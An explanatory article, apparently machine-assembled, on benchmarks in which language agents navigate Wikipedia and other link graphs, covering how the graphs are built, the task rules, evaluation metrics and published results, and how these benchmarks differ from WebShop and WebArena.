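# Benchmarks in which language agents navigate a website by its links, and how they differ from WebShop and WebArena

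## What a link-following task asks of an agent

A link-following benchmark tests whether a program can get from one page of a website to another by choosing hyperlinks, without seeing a map of the site. Most of these benchmarks use Wikipedia because they grew out of a game people play there. Researchers first used the game to study human common sense, began testing trained neural networks with it in 2016, and now use it to test large language models.

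*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical trial. The start was the Wikipedia page for Pierrefitte-sur-Aire, a small French commune, and the goal was the page for fibrin, the protein that forms blood clots. Most of the links on the first page led to other French communes, but a few led to Verdun, the larger town of Bar-le-Duc, and France. The two language models that played this trial, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both picked France. Gemini wrote that an article about a whole country might lead to "Health in France", then to medicine, blood and fibrin. Each model then had to choose again from the links on the France page.

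The agent is the program that chooses which links to follow. A page is one article, and a link is a hyperlink to another page of the same site. Links run one way. Pierrefitte-sur-Aire links to France, but the France article need not link back. Each move along a link is a hop. Pierrefitte-sur-Aire is the start page and Fibrin is the target page. The query is the text that tells the agent what to find. Here it is just the target's title, but some benchmarks withhold the title and give a sentence or two from the target page instead, which is a rather different problem. The step budget is the number of moves after which an unfinished trial counts as a failure. Ziomek and colleagues allow 30 moves, and *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (Hickey, Knight and Bishop, 2026) allows 100. The success rate is the share of trials in which the agent reaches the target.

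A site's hyperlink graph consists of all its pages and the links between them. If a program held the whole graph, the task would be trivial, because a standard search algorithm could find the shortest path length, meaning the fewest hops between start and target. The agent sees only the links on its current page, so the task is partially observed. It cannot try every link in turn, because each try uses up a step, but it can draw on knowledge from elsewhere. For example, choosing France as a way to reach fibrin requires knowledge that fibrin belongs to medicine, that countries have health systems, and that an encyclopedia is likely to connect the two.

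### The game before the benchmark

Wikipedia users had played a link-following game casually for some time before anyone studied it. In 2009, *Wikispeedia* (West, Pineau and Precup) described an online version that recorded every click. The player gets two articles and tries to reach the second from the first in as few clicks as possible, using only the links in the articles along the way. There is no penalty for going back.

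West and colleagues wanted to measure how closely two concepts are related, rather than how good the players were. Wikipedia's link structure alone is a poor guide to relatedness. Baseball and Archimedes are both two links from the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, though only Archimedes has much to do with him. The clicks of people trying to reach a goal also reflect common sense about which concepts are related. So West and colleagues estimated, for each link, the probability that a player aiming at a given goal would take it, and gave the click a distance in bits equal to the negative logarithm of that probability, so that more surprising clicks added more distance. They summed these distances from an article to the goal. They then divided the total by a similar quantity for the goal itself, based on how often a random clicker would land there, so that an obscure goal would not seem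 remote from everything because it is hard to reach. Nine games aimed at Noam Chomsky were enough for the measure to place Linguistics closest to him.

People don't always take the shortest route. In one recorded game, a player who had to get from Seychelles to Great Lakes went through Fishing, North America and Canada. The computed shortest route, through Asia and American English, is one click shorter, but a person is unlikely to think of it.

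Wikispeedia ran on a condensed Wikipedia of about 4,600 articles, taken from a CD edition. The 2009 analysis covered only 1,694 games, but the later public release of the data, Stanford SNAP's *Wikispeedia navigation paths*, lists 51,318 finished paths and 24,875 that players left unfinished. It also lists 4,604 articles and 119,882 links, or about 26 links per article. The site is small enough that almost any two articles lie within a few clicks of each other. The link density and small size both matter when someone compares these human paths with a machine's performance on the full encyclopedia.

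### How people find their way

The fullest account of what players do is *Human Wayfinding in Information Networks* (West and Leskovec, 2012), which analysed more than 30,000 finished games. One of its examples starts at Dik-dik, a small antelope, and ends at Albert Einstein. The player clicked Water, then Electron, then Atom, did not find the expected link to Einstein there, went back to Electron, and reached Einstein through Quantum mechanics. There was a shorter route from Water through Germany. The first click brought the player within two links of Einstein, but the player got no closer until reaching Quantum mechanics.

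People are fairly efficient at this. The median shortest path was 3 clicks, and the median human path was 4 clicks excluding those that players took back, or 5 including them. But these figures cover only finished games, and players abandoned 54% of games. Longer games give players more chances to quit, so the finished ones tend to be short and easy. West and Leskovec found that about one player in ten gave up at each step, whatever the step, and used that rate to estimate the distribution if nobody ever quit. The median rose from 5 clicks to 6, and the mean from 5.8 to 8.9. The typical game therefore stays reasonably short, but the long games are much longer than the raw data suggest.

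West and Leskovec found a common pattern in players' routes by following, click by click, only the games whose shortest possible path was three clicks. The start page had about 30 links on average, and the page after the first click had between 80 and 100. Players began by leaving their obscure starting point for a hub, a page with links into many different subjects, even when the hub had little to do with the target. Going from Pierrefitte-sur-Aire to France is an example. After that, each page's text was more similar to the target's than the last. In long games, there was a stretch in the middle where the player wandered and neither the number of links nor the similarity to the target changed much.

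A hub has more links that bring the player closer to the target than the start page does, but it also has far more links that don't, so a random click from a hub is less likely to help than a random click from the start page. A hub is an advantage for a player who can tell which links lead closer to the target.

To check that players switch from one rule to another, West and Leskovec fitted a logistic regression at each position along the path to distinguish links that people clicked from links that nobody clicked. It used two features: how many links the next page has, and how close that page is to the target in Wikipedia's category tree. The number of links mattered more at the start, but closeness to the target overtook it at the second or third click, and earlier in the more efficient games. The model was right about 90% of the time on the first click, about 65% on the second, and between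 55% and 65% from then on, where guessing would give 50%. The hub rule explains openings very well. Topic closeness helps predict later clicks, but it leaves most of what people do in the middle of a game unexplained.

West and Leskovec attribute the success of this crude strategy to how Wikipedia's links are distributed. If all other articles are ranked by how similar their text is to a given article's, the chance that the article links to the one at rank *r* falls roughly as 1/*r*. The hundredth most similar article is thus about a tenth as likely to receive a link as the tenth. An article therefore has many links to closely related subjects and a few to distant ones. Players can use the distant links to reach the right subject area and the close ones to reach the target. The fit is only approximate, and text similarity is a rough stand-in for people's own sense of relatedness.

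In most subjects, players most often finished by staying in the target's own category for the last few pages, and these games wasted more clicks than average. The most common detour was through geography, which supplied 20% of the articles near the end of games with non-geographical targets. This suggests that people organize much of what they know by country.

### From game to machine test

Nogueira and Cho (2016) took up the game in *WebNav* because they thought text games were too limited to test language understanding. In a text game, the program reads a description of its surroundings and decides what to do. Researchers were trying the methods on these games that had recently enabled neural networks to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen alone. The largest game world in Karthik Narasimhan's experiments used 1,340 different words, and the largest in Ji He's used 2,258. The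 descriptions rarely went beyond what one could see in the current scene. Wikipedia, by contrast, is written by people for other people, includes abstract ideas and has no limit on vocabulary.

Nogueira and Cho also objected that an Atari player has the same moves throughout the game, four directions and a couple of buttons. On a website, the possible moves are the links on the current page, so they differ from page to page. Nogueira and Cho call this a state-dependent action space. An agent can't learn that the third link is usually a good choice, because it leads somewhere different on every page. The agent has to judge each link by what it is about. Moves also changed with the scene in some earlier text games, but they vary much more in Nogueira and Cho's version of Wikipedia, where a page may have no links or as many as 300.

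WikiNav uses the whole English Wikipedia, more than 5 million pages, while the game Wikispeedia uses a few thousand articles. Software called WebNav converts the site into the task. Instead of the target's name, the agent gets a passage from the target page as its query, and any page that contains the passage counts as a target. When the agent thinks it has reached a target, it has to stop and declare the current page its answer.

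Nogueira and Cho wrote out a sample trial by hand to show what the task demands. The query is a sentence about an epic that has influenced the West since Antoine Galland first translated it in the 18th century. The route starts at Wikipedia's list of main topics and goes through the literature category and Literary science to the target, History of literature. At the first page, the agent has to use the word "translated" to work out that "epic" means a kind of literary work and is not an adjective meaning "huge". At Literary science it has six links to consider, and "18th century" should point it towards history. The order in which the agent follows the query's two themes, literature and history, affects the length of the route. A player in the original game knows the destination and has to find the way, but this agent has to work out the destination too.

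### Two benchmarks that look similar

WebShop and WebArena also have an agent click through web pages to reach a goal, but their tasks require different things of it than link-following tests do, so the scores are not directly comparable.

In WikiNav, an agent can only follow a link or stop, as Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *WebShop*. Their own benchmark is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products from Amazon. The agent gets a written request, such as one for black-and-blue sneakers that have puffy soles, do well in the rain and cost less than 90 dollars. It has to type search queries, open products, choose options such as colour and size, and press the button to buy.

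*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2023) sets everyday tasks on working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a discussion forum and a site for software projects. Some tasks ask for a fact, such as when the user last bought shampoo. Others require the agent to change the site state, the data stored behind the site, for example by posting a question on the forum or deleting a scammer's reviews. In one task, the agent must plan a tour of Pittsburgh's art museums and write the route into a project's README file. WebArena scores such tasks with a functional check, a program that checks whether the file has the right contents, regardless of which pages the agent visited.

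## How a website is turned into a graph

WebShop and WebArena each need a working website, with a search engine or a database behind it. A link-following benchmark needs only the text of every page and a record of which page links to which. In *End-to-End Goal-Driven Web Navigation*, Nogueira and Cho (2016) describe how their program WebNav produces both from a site's starting address and then draws queries from the same pages. A reviewer for NIPS, which accepted the paper, found the task almost indistinguishable from Wikispeedia and thought the contribution lay mainly in the software, the datasets and the experiments (NIPS reviews of *End-to-End Goal-Driven Web Navigation*, 2016).

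### Pages become nodes, links become edges

WebNav first reads the whole site. Each page becomes a node with an identifier, written *s* with a number, and a cleaning function reduces the page's HTML to plain text. When one page links to another on the same site, WebNav adds a directed edge from the first node to the second, but it adds no edges for links that leave the site.

The cleaning function depends on how a site lays out its pages. WebNav includes one for Wikipedia, and users can supply their own for other sites (Nogueira, 2019, *Learning Representations and Agents for Information Retrieval*, doctoral thesis). For Wikipedia, Nogueira and Cho left out pages whose titles begin with "Wikipedia", which deal with running the encyclopedia, and cut the References, External Links, Bibliography and Partial Bibliography sections from each article. The agent can't follow links that the cleaning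 step removes.

### One example from a small site

An invented site of eight pages is enough to show the remaining steps.

| Node | Page | One sentence of its text | Links to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*1 | Main topics | The main topics are science and history. | Science, History |
| *s*2 | Science | Science explains nature through observation and experiment. | Main topics, Astronomy |
| *s*3 | History | History is the study of the human past. | Main topics, Science |
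| *s*4 | Astronomy | Astronomers study planets, stars and galaxies. | Science, Galileo, Copernicus |
| *s*5 | Galileo | He spent his last years under house arrest for defending another man's theory. | Astronomy, Copernicus, House arrest |
| *s*6 | Copernicus | In 1543 he published the theory that the Earth travels around the Sun. | Astronomy |
| *s*7 | House arrest | A person under house arrest may not leave home. | none |
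| *s*8 | Sidereus Nuncius | This book of 1610 reports four moons of Jupiter. | Galileo |

WebNav makes each example by taking a random walk. The walk begins at the start page, here Main topics, and follows randomly chosen links for a fixed number of steps. The page where it ends is the target. WebNav then picks a query from the five candidates in the target's text whose words are most distinctive (frequent on that page and rare elsewhere).

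Suppose a four-step walk goes from Main topics through Science, Astronomy and Galileo to Copernicus. Nogueira and Cho write the resulting example as a tuple, *X* = (*q*, *s*\*, *p*\*), which here consists of:

- *q*, the query: "In 1543 he published the theory that the Earth travels around the Sun."
- *s*\*, the target: Copernicus
- *p*\*, the path: Main topics, Science, Astronomy, Galileo, Copernicus

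An agent under test gets the query but not the target or the path, which are used in training to give the agent a correct route to imitate. The route need not be the shortest. Astronomy links directly to Copernicus, so three hops would have been enough. A four-step walk can also double back, going from Main topics to Science, back to Main topics, to Science again and then to Astronomy, which is only two hops from the start. The target is therefore at most as many hops from the start as there are steps in the walk.

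Random walks also favour pages that many others link to. If every link on a page is equally likely to be followed, a four-step walk from Main topics ends at Astronomy ten times in 36 and at House arrest once in 36. It never ends at Sidereus Nuncius, because no page links there. Zaheer, Marino and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Navigate Wikipedia by Taking Random Walks*, point out that forward walks do not pick targets evenly. They also tried walking backwards from an evenly chosen target, but these walks often got stuck at nodes with no incoming links, and the training examples were too similar.

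Finally, WebNav divides the examples into a training set, a validation set for checking the agent during development, and a test set. Each target page belongs to only one set. If Copernicus is a test target, no training query comes from its page, but a training path to another page may still pass through it. The agent is tested with new queries on the same graph it was trained on.

In some experiments, Zaheer and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the training and test graphs shared no nodes or links, so an agent couldn't do well by memorizing the training graph. They ranked all nodes by their number of incoming links and assigned the odd ranks to the training graph and the even ranks to the test graph. Each graph had 200,000 nodes.

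### WikiNav's size

Nogueira and Cho made WikiNav by running WebNav on a copy of English Wikipedia from September 2015. Pages have 462.5 words and 4.29 links on average, and their length ranges from one word to 132,881. Every trial starts at the page "Category:Main topic classifications".

Longer walks reach more pages and so give more examples. WikiNav has 6,000 training examples from two-step walks, 1 million from four-step walks and 12 million from eight-step walks. The test sets have 1,000 examples for two-step walks and 20,000 for each of the other lengths.

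The average of 4.29 links is oddly low. *enwiki-2023*, a graph of English Wikipedia from mid-2023 by the Laboratory for Web Algorithmics (LAW) in Milan, has 6.6 million pages with an average of 24.9 links each. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a page. Zaheer and colleagues describe the 2016 graph as having 12 million nodes and 51.5 million links, or 4.29 links per node. The average therefore probably covers 12 million nodes, although this seems to contradict Nogueira and Cho's count of more than five million pages. The additional nodes could be redirects, which only forward a reader from one title to another and which LAW leaves out.

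Redirects can't explain the whole gap, because even if seven million of the nodes were redirects with one link each, the other five million would have only about nine links on average. The maximum of 300 links on a page also looks like a cap, which would lower the average further. An agent in WikiNav usually has fewer links to choose from than a person reading Wikipedia, and fewer routes to any given page.

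Nogueira and Cho made a second set of queries from the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. They started with more than 300,000 clues and kept the 133,000 whose answer is the title of a Wikipedia article, which becomes the target. One clue describes the man whose theory Galileo spent eight years under house arrest for supporting. On the small site, the target is again the Copernicus page, but the clue does not come from that page and shares more words with the Galileo page. In this set, the path to the target averages 5.8 hops and is never longer than ten.

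### Later graphs

Later researchers built their own graphs and made different choices about what counts as a node and which pages to keep.

| Graph | Source | Nodes | Links per node | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiNav, Nogueira and Cho | English Wikipedia, September 2015 | Pages, over 5 million | 4.29 | |
| Zaheer and colleagues | English Wikipedia, June 2017 and December 2018 | Paragraphs, 36.3 and 38.5 million | About 10 | Adds links that Wikipedia lacks |
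| LLM-WikiRace, Ziomek and colleagues | Wikipedia, 23 June 2025 | Pages, 549,232 | Under 50 on 71% of pages | Keeps only pages that can all reach one another |
| Hickey and colleagues, encyclopedias | Wikipedia in Bengali, Chinese, English, French and Russian | Pages, 158,000 to 6.9 million | 20 to 45 | Covers five languages |
| Hickey and colleagues, academic papers | OpenAlex, five fields | Papers, 4 to 20 million | 1.9 to 27.6 | Treats citations as two-way links |

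Zaheer and colleagues split each article into blocks of about 100 words, partly because most language models at the time could not process a whole article at once. Wikipedia usually links a name only where it first appears, so the later blocks of an article would have few links. They therefore ran software that recognizes names and added a link for each repeated mention. They also linked every block to the blocks before and after it.

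The median shortest path in their graph is 15 hops, while the average distance in LAW's graph of whole pages is 4.94. Some of the difference probably comes from moving through articles block by block. If a link takes the agent to the top of an article, a target in the twentieth block is 19 hops away unless another link leads there directly. Hop counts on the two kinds of graph are not comparable.

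The number of links in a whole-page graph depends on who builds it. Hickey and colleagues took links from the text of articles, because Wikipedia's own link database also includes links from the navigation boxes at the bottom of pages, which a language model would have trouble reading. They followed redirects to the real article, as LAW did. Their English graph has 43 links per page, with 4% more pages than LAW's and 79% more links in total. Wikipedia's growth can't explain so large a difference, so it must come from how the two groups extract and count links.

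#### Dead ends and unreachable pages

On the small site, House arrest is a dead end because an agent that goes there can't leave. Sidereus Nuncius is unreachable because an agent can start there but can't get there from another page. Of the 56 pairs of a start page and a different target page, 43 have a path from start to target. On LAW's graph, 87.78% of such pairs have one.

Unreachable pages are far more common than dead ends. In the English graph of Hickey and colleagues, 8.23% of pages are unreachable and 0.32% are dead ends. Almost a quarter of pages in the Bengali and Chinese graphs are unreachable. A benchmark that picked targets at random would include trials that no agent could complete. Hickey and colleagues avoid this by drawing random pairs of pages and discarding those with no path between them, but they keep the dead ends, where an agent can get stuck.

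Ziomek and colleagues go further and keep only the largest set of pages that can all reach one another. Doing the same to the small site removes House arrest and Sidereus Nuncius and leaves six pages. A path to the target then exists from every page, so a wrong turn never makes it unreachable, although the agent may run out of steps.

The cut seems to remove too few pages to explain why only 549,232 remain. In LAW's graph, at most 12.22% of ordered pairs lack a path, so at least 75% of pairs must have paths in both directions. The largest set of mutually reachable pages must therefore hold at least three quarters of the encyclopedia, or about 5 million pages. The LLM-WikiRace graph has roughly a tenth of that, so something else must have removed most of the pages. This affects the trials, because removing pages can lengthen the shortest path between the remaining ones but never shorten it.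 The shortest paths in LLM-WikiRace run from 3 to 8 hops, and some of the longest might well be shorter on the full site.

#### Frozen copies

These benchmarks all run on saved copies of Wikipedia, not the live site. Wikipedia asks people who need this much data to download a copy, to spare its servers. A frozen copy also makes scores comparable, which is why Ziomek and colleagues fixed the date of theirs. The live site changes quickly. Between their June 2017 and December 2018 copies, Zaheer and colleagues counted 404,773 new articles and 58,476 deleted ones, and links changed among the remaining articles too. They made use of these changes by training on the older copy and testing on the newer one, where a memorized route might no longer work.

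The copy goes out of date, however, so a language model trained on more recent text may predict a link that is missing because editors added it after the copy was made. By contrast, OpenAlex, the catalogue of academic papers, does not offer old versions for download, so anyone who rebuilt those graphs today would get slightly different ones.

### Does it work beyond Wikipedia?

Another NIPS reviewer doubted that WebNav would produce meaningful datasets from anything except Wikipedia. Nogueira and Cho did not offer a second site as an example. The academic graphs that Hickey and colleagues published in October 2026 are a partial test of the reviewer's claim, although different software produced them.

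OpenAlex has records of more than 200 million academic works. In these graphs, each paper is a node, its abstract is the text of the page, and its citations are the links. A paper can cite only earlier work, so an agent that could move only to cited papers could no longer reach its target after choosing a paper older than the target. Hickey and colleagues therefore let the agent move from a paper to those it cites and to those that cite it.

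The results depend on how densely the papers in a field cite one another. In physics and astronomy, papers have 27.6 links on average, and 19% have none. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 64% of its targets there and 71% on English Wikipedia, a difference within the margin of error. In arts and humanities, papers have only 1.9 links on average, and 70% have none. The best program tried on that graph reached 9% of its targets, even though every trial had a solution. Many trials ended at papers with no unvisited neighbours, because the agents were not allowed to return to a paper they had already seen. This may be partly because the builders kept only articles from each field and left out books, which humanities scholars cite a great deal.

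The reviewer was too pessimistic about the task, which also works on physics papers that are unlike encyclopedia articles, but the doubt about ordinary websites still stands. Researchers cite papers because of what they are about, much as Wikipedia's editors choose links, and an agent can use that to guess where a link leads. On the website of a shop or a government department, many links are menu items that appear on every page, and these give an agent little help in finding a sentence several pages away.

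## What the agent sees and may do on each page

A website's graph and a list of queries become a test once someone decides what the agent may read, which moves it has and what counts as success. Nogueira and Cho write the whole task as a tuple, *T* = (*A*, *s*S, *G*, *q*, *R*, Ω), which consists of:

- *A*, the agent
- *s*S, the start page
- *G*, the hyperlink graph
- *q*, the query, one or more sentences from a page of the site
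- *R*, the reward, which is the agent's score for the trial
- Ω, four rules that limit what the agent may do

At each step the agent reads the text of its current page and either follows one of the page's links or stops. Stopping ends the trial, and the reward is 1 if the current page contains the query and 0 if it doesn't. The agent gets no reward for passing through a target page without stopping there.

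The task is partially observed, and the agent isn't given a map of the links between pages, even one without the pages' text. The available actions depend on the current page, so no fixed set of outputs fits every page. Nogueira and Cho's agents instead score each link on the current page and the option to stop, then turn the scores into probabilities, so they can only choose links on that page. A language model writes its choice as text and can name a link that isn't there. When a model named an article that was not on the list, Hickey and colleagues gave it up to four more tries and counted the trial as a failure if none succeeded.

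### One trial, move by move

On the eight-page site from the previous section, the agent starts at Main topics with the query "In 1543 he published the theory that the Earth travels around the Sun." The target is the Copernicus page. As in WikiNav, the agent can read the text of every page linked from the current page before it chooses.

| Current page | What the agent reads on the linked pages | Actions | Pages it has not yet seen |
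|---|---|---|---|
| Main topics | Science is about observation and experiment; History is about the human past | Science, History, stop | Astronomy, Galileo, Copernicus, House arrest, Sidereus Nuncius |
| Science | Main topics again; Astronomy is about planets, stars and galaxies | Main topics, Astronomy, stop | Galileo, Copernicus, House arrest, Sidereus Nuncius |
| Astronomy | Science again; Galileo defended another man's theory; Copernicus contains the query | Science, Galileo, Copernicus, stop | House arrest, Sidereus Nuncius |
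| Copernicus | Astronomy again | Astronomy, stop | House arrest, Sidereus Nuncius |

The first choice is the hardest because the date in the query points to History, the Earth and the Sun point to Science, and neither page mentions astronomy. Choosing History would add only one hop, because it links to Science. The choice at Astronomy is easy, because the query appears word for word in the text of a linked page. The agent has to stop at Copernicus. If it had stopped at Galileo, a page about a man and a theory, it would have scored 0.

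So the look ahead makes the last hop much easier than the others, at least for a program that can compare strings of words. Nogueira and Cho's agents could not do this because they received each page as the average of its word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings). Averaging loses the order of the words and mixes each sentence with the rest of the page.

### Why the agent has to stop

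Researchers who test robots and simulated agents in buildings have argued against ending a trial as soon as the agent reaches a target. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommends that every agent have a special action to signal that it has finished, and that evaluators judge its position at that moment. Otherwise an agent could succeed by stumbling on the goal without recognizing it. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017), a test in which agents follow written directions, also requires the agent to stop, but adds a second success rate, calculated as if each agent had stopped at the point on its route closest to the goal. The difference between the two rates shows how often an agent reached the goal but failed to recognize it.

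Later link-following tests dropped the stop action. In LLM-WikiRace and in Hickey and colleagues' games, the trial ends when the agent reaches the target. This changes little, because the agent knows the target's title and can see it in the list of links. Zaheer and colleagues also end the trial on arrival, even in a version where the agent gets only one sentence from the target's text. The change matters more there, because an agent that reaches the target without recognizing it succeeds, whereas it would fail in WikiNav.

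### Four rules against exhaustive search

Without further rules, a program that understands no language would succeed in every trial. It could use breadth-first search, reading every page one hop from the start, then every page two hops away, and so on, checking each for the exact words of the query. This always works because WebNav picks each target by following links from the start page, so a path to it exists. On the small site, the search would find the query by the sixth page at the latest. On Wikipedia, it might have to read millions of pages, but the reward would still be 1.

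Nogueira and Cho's main defence is a limit, N_n, of four on the number of links the agent may follow from any one page. No page on the small site has more than three links, so this limit would have no effect there. With a limit of one, an agent that went from Astronomy to Galileo could not later return to Astronomy and try Copernicus.

Nogueira and Cho say that WikiNav's limit of four links per page alone defeats breadth-first search, but by itself the limit is fairly loose. It allows 65,536 routes over eight hops and more than four billion over 16. Their agents explored far fewer because they used a beam search, which keeps only the four most probable routes at each hop. A WikiNav agent therefore explores up to four routes at once, whereas a model in LLM-WikiRace follows only one. A NIPS reviewer asked Nogueira and Cho why they chose a beam width of four and wanted to see other values, but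 the published WikiNav results use only four.

Their next rule is that the agent's memory must be smaller than the task. An agent with unlimited memory could store the site during training, or piece the graph together from earlier trials, and then look up the answer. The rule sets no numerical limit, and it is hard to apply to large language models, which have usually been trained on Wikipedia. Ziomek and colleagues allow models to use this knowledge and count its use as part of what LLM-WikiRace tests.

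The hop limit, N_h, stops an agent from wandering until it happens on the target. Nogueira and Cho call it optional and explain it as a way to limit computation. They write that the agent moves up to N_h hops away from the start, which a reviewer found confusing. Read literally, this would let an agent go back and forth between Main topics and Science forever, because it would never be more than one hop from the start. But elsewhere they call N_h the maximum number of allowed hops, so a limit on moves is the more natural reading.

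Finally, the query must come from a page at least two hops from the start. The agent can read the linked pages, so it would find a query from a page one hop away before making a move. Random walks often end closer than two hops. The small site has four possible two-step walks from Main topics. Two return to Main topics, and one goes through History to Science, which is one hop from the start. Only the fourth, to Astronomy, gives a valid target.

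Since the query is a sentence from a page, an ordinary search engine with an index of the site could find it by matching words. One reviewer therefore doubted that the task tested language understanding. However, the memory rule forbids stored copies of the site, including an index. The task makes most sense as practice for searching material that nobody has indexed. Nogueira and Cho mention pages that are hidden or generated on request, and Hickey and colleagues mention document collections too large to index.

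### How much the agent sees of each link

The main choice in designing such a benchmark is how much the agent can learn about a page before visiting it. WikiNav gives the agent the full text of every page linked from the current one. If the current page has the maximum number of links and the linked pages are of average length, the agent receives about 139,000 words for a single decision. Processing them takes little computation if a program has already turned each page into one list of numbers, but a great deal if a language model has to read the words.

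In Zaheer and colleagues' smaller experiments, the agent saw the text of each linked paragraph. When they also trained the part of the program that reads text, they ran short of computer memory, so the agent saw only the words of each link on the current page. This second agent did better, but it had also learned to read text specifically for this task, so the comparison doesn't show how much seeing the linked text helps.

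Hickey and colleagues measured the difference more directly, using embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On each page, their agent took the link whose text was closest in meaning to a summary of the target. They ran six models twice, first with the opening 1,000 characters of each linked article (or the abstract of each physics paper) and then with titles alone.

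| Model | Wikipedia, summaries | Wikipedia, titles | Physics, summaries | Physics, titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllMPNetBase | 50% | 34% | 63% | 34% |
| DistilRoberta | 44% | 30% | 58% | 27% |
| E5-Large | 53% | 29% | 52% | 50% |
| E5-Small | 53% | 17% | 41% | 49% |
| MiniLM-L6 | 47% | 35% | 57% | 33% |
| Roberta | 47% | 42% | 61% | 26% |

All six models did worse on Wikipedia with titles alone. Hickey and colleagues call the drop measurable but not catastrophic, which understates it for E5-Small, whose success rate fell by two thirds. Roberta's fall of five points is within the margin of error. The physics results are harder to explain. Physics titles average 87 characters, against 20 on Wikipedia, so they should reveal more. The two E5 models managed with titles alone, but the other four lost 24 to 35 points.

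The language models in the same study saw only titles, because summaries would have made the prompts too long. The study also had to limit the list to 500 titles for OpenAI's GPT models and 200 for the rest, and every language model did better with a shorter list. The main comparison is therefore between embedding models that read summaries and language models that read titles.

Link titles alone can be enough for an agent to reach the target eventually. *Textual understanding boost in the WikiRace* (Ebrahimi, Fuhrman and colleagues, 2025) used an embedding model to pick the link whose title was closest to the target's, on a part of Wikipedia with about 100,000 articles. The agent won three games out of ten. With a memory of visited pages and a preference for new ones, it won all ten, but it was allowed up to 5,000 hops per game and used 155 on average, while a human player needed 45. Without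 the memory, it lost games because it went round in circles. Hickey and colleagues forbid their agents to return to a page for the same reason. Ziomek and colleagues allow returns, but list the visited pages in the prompt and leave it to the model to avoid them.

### Does it help to read the current page?

The LLM-WikiRace prompt contains the titles of the current and target pages, the pages visited so far and a numbered list of links. It leaves out the text of the current article. The model replies with the number of a link. Ziomek and colleagues argue that this matches what a player knows, since the player has already reached the page and has to choose among links by name. That is only partly right, because a person playing the game sees each link inside a sentence. Their practical reasons are stronger. Article text would more than double the length of the prompt, and anyone running the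 test would have to store a local copy of Wikipedia of about 100 gigabytes or send a great many requests to its servers.

To check the effect, they added a summary of the current page to the prompt for six open models. The results were mixed:

| Model | Easy games, without and with summary | Medium games, without and with summary |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 41.5%, 46.5% | 4.7%, 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 70.5%, 75.5% | 20.7%, 20.0% |
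| Gemma 3 27B | 80.5%, 82.0% | 30.0%, 29.3% |
| Llama 3 3B | 51.5%, 31.0% | 6.7%, 0.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.5%, 63.5% | 14.0%, 5.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.0%, 41.0% | 4.0%, 3.3% |

There are 200 easy games, so a gain of five points is only ten games, which could be chance. The 20-point loss for the smallest Llama model is too large to be chance. Perhaps small models are distracted by text that doesn't help them choose. All six models are fairly small, and the strongest models, which were not tested, might make better use of a summary.

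### Trimming the list of links

Ziomek and colleagues show the model at most 50 links per page. About 29% of the pages in their graph have 50 or more. On pages with more than 50, the environment (the program that runs the game) keeps the 50 links with the shortest paths to the target and shuffles them. The model never sees the distances, but it may still benefit from this selection.

If the limit on the small site were two links, then at Astronomy, with Copernicus as the target, the environment would keep Copernicus and Galileo and drop Science, the only link that leads away from the target. The model could not make the mistake of choosing it. On a real hub this could matter a lot, because the trimming removes many of the links the model would otherwise have to rule out. It may also give a hint about the target. If the France page kept only the 50 links closest to fibrin, a good many might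 be about medicine or chemistry, which would suggest where to go. Since players tend to pass through hubs, the trimming probably affects more than 29% of moves.

To test for this, Ziomek and colleagues replaced the 50 nearest links with the single best link and random others. Most models' scores barely changed. GPT-5 Mini went from 46% to 47% on medium games, and Gemma 3 27B stayed at 30%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 53% to 33% on medium games and from 10% to 3% on hard ones. It may have used the sorted list in a way the others didn't, though Ziomek and colleagues offer no explanation. Llama 3 70B has the same scores under both methods at all three difficulty levels, which would be a surprising coincidence over 450 games.

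The experiment probably understates how much the trimming helps, because both versions always include the best link and give the model at most 50 choices, where a person might face several hundred. Ziomek and colleagues also found that Llama 3 70B did worse as the limit rose from 30 links to 50 and then 70. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini were the only closed models in the comparison, so it is unclear how much the sorted list raises the strongest models' scores. The page-summary experiment also seems to have used the random lists, because its scores without a summary match the random-list scores for all five models that appear in both experiments.

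### Should a slow success count as much as a quick one?

On the small site, the shortest route from Main topics to Copernicus takes three hops. An agent could also get there in seven, going to History, Science, back to Main topics, Science again, Astronomy, Galileo and then Copernicus. Either route earns a reward of 1 if the agent stops at Copernicus. Two of Nogueira and Cho's reviewers objected to this. One asked why the reward didn't depend on the number of hops. The other wrote that reaching the target in N steps and in 2N steps should earn different rewards, and asked for the average number of steps to appear beside the scores.

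Later tests report step counts alongside the yes-or-no success rate. Ziomek and colleagues count suboptimal steps (those beyond the shortest path), and Hickey and colleagues do much the same. Both average only over games the agent won, which can make a weak agent look better than it is. In LLM-WikiRace, Gemma 3 12B won one hard game out of 100 and took four extra steps in it. Gemini 3.1 won 29 and averaged 5.8 extra steps, so it looks less efficient.

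The step budget also affects these averages. LLM-WikiRace allows 30 steps and its shortest paths are at least three steps long, so a winning agent can take at most 27 extra steps. Hickey and colleagues allow 100 steps, and GPT-4o averaged 21.6 extra steps in the English Wikipedia games it won. They count articles visited, but not repeated tries when a model names a link that doesn't exist.

Ebrahimi and colleagues count each lost game as 5,000 hops instead of leaving it out, which distorts the average in a different way. Their agent without a memory averaged 3,502.1 hops over ten games, and its seven losses contributed 3,500 of that average. Its three wins therefore took 21 hops in total, an average of seven each. The overall average almost entirely reflects how often the agent lost.

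Success weighted by path length (SPL), a measure from *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, combines the two more evenly. A failed trial scores 0, and a successful trial scores the shortest path length divided by the length of the path taken. On the small site, the three-hop route would score 1 and the seven-hop route would score 3/7, about 0.43. The final score is the average over all trials.

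But SPL compares an agent's route with the shortest path, and *StopWatch* (2026), a paper on agents that look for objects in simulated spaces, argues that this is fair only if the agent already knows where the goal is. The paper therefore adds a second version of the score, which replaces the shortest path with the route of an expert program that has to explore. Counting extra steps has the same weakness as SPL, and a link-following test could similarly use human routes, such as those recorded in Wikispeedia, as its standard.

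## How hop count and query length set the difficulty

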